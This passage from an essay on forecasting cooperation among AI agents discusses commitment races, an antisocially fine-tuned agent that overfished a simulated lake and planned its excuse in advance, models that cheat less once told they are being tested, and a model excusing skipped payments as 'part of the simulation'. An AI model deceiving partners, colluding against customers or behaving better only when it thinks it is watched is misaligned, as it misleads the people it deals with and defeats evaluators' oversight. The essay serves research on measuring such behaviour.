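Another answer is that neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement. Suppose A and B could fight over a prize worth 100, at a cost of 10 each, and A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 45 per cent if B does. A then expects 65 from a surprise attack and B expects 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the prize can remove both sides' temptation to attack. Greater intelligence doesn't change these numbers. Only something outside the bargain, such as monitoring or an enforceable promise, can make the agreement safe.

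Agents that can make irrevocable commitments create a further danger. If A commits to taking 70 before B has committed to anything, B's best choice is to accept 30. Each side therefore has reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the other, and if both commit to taking 70, they fight. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Faster thinking doesn't obviously help, because the other side thinks faster too. In *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) accept that very capable agents might solve the problems of trust and private information, but argue that conflict could still arise from incompatible commitments or from agents that want to harm others for its own sake.

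Greater capability can also make an agent better at exploiting others. *Social Priors* (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B further training that left it with antisocial expectations, then placed one such agent among four ordinary ones in the simulated fishery. The four could sustain the lake on their own, but with the newcomer every group failed before the twelfth month. In one run, the newcomer took 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. It had planned its excuse before the catch, and when challenged it promised to take 10 the next time. In the 2024 experiment, groups of GPT-4o agents always saved the fishery despite a newcomer told to be selfish, so the danger depends on the other agents as well as on the exploiter.

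Both sides rely on conditions that the experiments leave out. Nearly all the games in the published comparisons make everyone's payoffs public, so Fearon's information problem can't arise. Few let agents bind themselves before they know whom they face. The pessimistic case also depends on deception improving faster than detection, and none of these studies tests stronger deceivers against equally improved defenders. A repeated bargaining game with hidden costs, run on several generations of models from the same developer, would be more relevant to advanced agents than another prisoner's dilemma.

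### What could break a trend on the way

The goals people give their agents may matter more as the agents improve. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* offers a small example. Six players start with 40 units each and must together pay 120 into a pool over ten rounds. If they fall short, they lose whatever they have left with probability *p*. If everyone pays a fair share, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, so a group should pay only when *p* exceeds one half.

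The researchers then told the players that only their own final payoff mattered. Most of the five models contributed less when there was no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. The other four followed the stated goal partly or hardly at all. If later models follow such goals as closely as Luna did, their cooperation will depend mainly on what companies and users ask for, and results from prompts without a goal will be less useful for predicting how agents behave in real work.

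Stakes in real life also vary from one decision to the next, while most experiments repeat the same payoffs. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against an unforgiving partner costs 1 point in every later round. With a 99 per cent chance of another round each time, the expected loss is

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99 points

An agent that cares only about points should therefore cooperate when defecting once would gain it 1 point, but defect when doing so would gain it more than 99. A model could cooperate in every round of every published experiment and still defect the first time it had the chance to take over a market. Researchers can't test for this with games in which the gain from defecting never grows.

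New training methods could completely change how cooperative agents are to begin with. The sudden end of collusion in Opus 5.5 suggests that developers already alter cooperation through post-training, although Andon Labs did not test what caused it. The agent in *Social Priors* had the same size and original training as an ordinary Qwen model. A forecast based on capability would not have predicted either change in cooperation.

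### Models that recognise a test

A forecast also assumes that models behave in experiments as they would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to defend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test. Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the belief changed the model's behaviour.

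peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly in a task that tempts models to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an extra line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden shortcut.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
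| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling the models that they were in a test barely affected the older one but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. This doubled the apparent improvement from one model to the next, from 23 to 46 points. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task about cheating, not cooperation. But the same thing could happen in a social dilemma. A model released in 2026 would almost certainly recognise a prisoner's dilemma with lettered options as an experiment. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better in them, cooperation could appear to rise with capability even if behaviour outside tests had not changed.

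The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because a model that believes no real person will lose anything may defect or collude more readily than it would in a real business. In the vending simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs found that it often excused misconduct this way. Researchers don't know which effect is larger, so they can't correct for the bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

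Researchers could measure whether models cooperate differently when they recognise a test. They could present the same dilemma as an abstract game and as ordinary work, such as several agents drawing on one computing budget. They would run each version with and without a line stating that it is an evaluation, on several generations of models from one developer. If adding the line changed cooperation only in the newest models, older trends would be a poor guide to later ones. Reading the models' internal states would also help, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

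### An explanation that might carry over

A line fitted to one set of models gives no reason to expect the next model to fall on it, so we need an explanation that can be tested in situations beyond those it was meant to explain. The best candidate so far is the one suggested for CoopEval's results, that more capable models are better at pursuing the goal in their prompt. The auctions and the message board are fairly independent checks on this explanation. In the auctions, reasoning models tended to cooperate more once cooperation became profitable, and on the message board, agents posted more when posting was more likely to help them.

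There are also clear failures, such as the o1 groups that kept defecting in a repeated public goods game and the GPT-5 kings that emptied their own pool. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude is in some ways the most informative result, because the model was instructed to make money but had apparently learned a rule against price-fixing that outweighed the profit. Training can therefore override a model's incentives, at least while the stakes are simulated dollars, and greater capability does not seem to have weakened the rule.

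For much more capable agents, this explanation predicts cooperation where they interact repeatedly, can see what others did, and would lose long-term gains by defecting. This includes cooperation among sellers who could profit by colluding against their customers. In one-off or anonymous dealings, it predicts defection unless the agent's training or its principal's instructions rule that out. These predictions don't depend on a particular cooperation rate continuing to rise or fall, so they are safer to extend than any of the trend lines.

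They still depend on agents pursuing their stated goals and reading the situation correctly. They also don't cover bargaining with hidden information or early commitments, where two agents can each do what is best for their own goals and still end up in a damaging fight.
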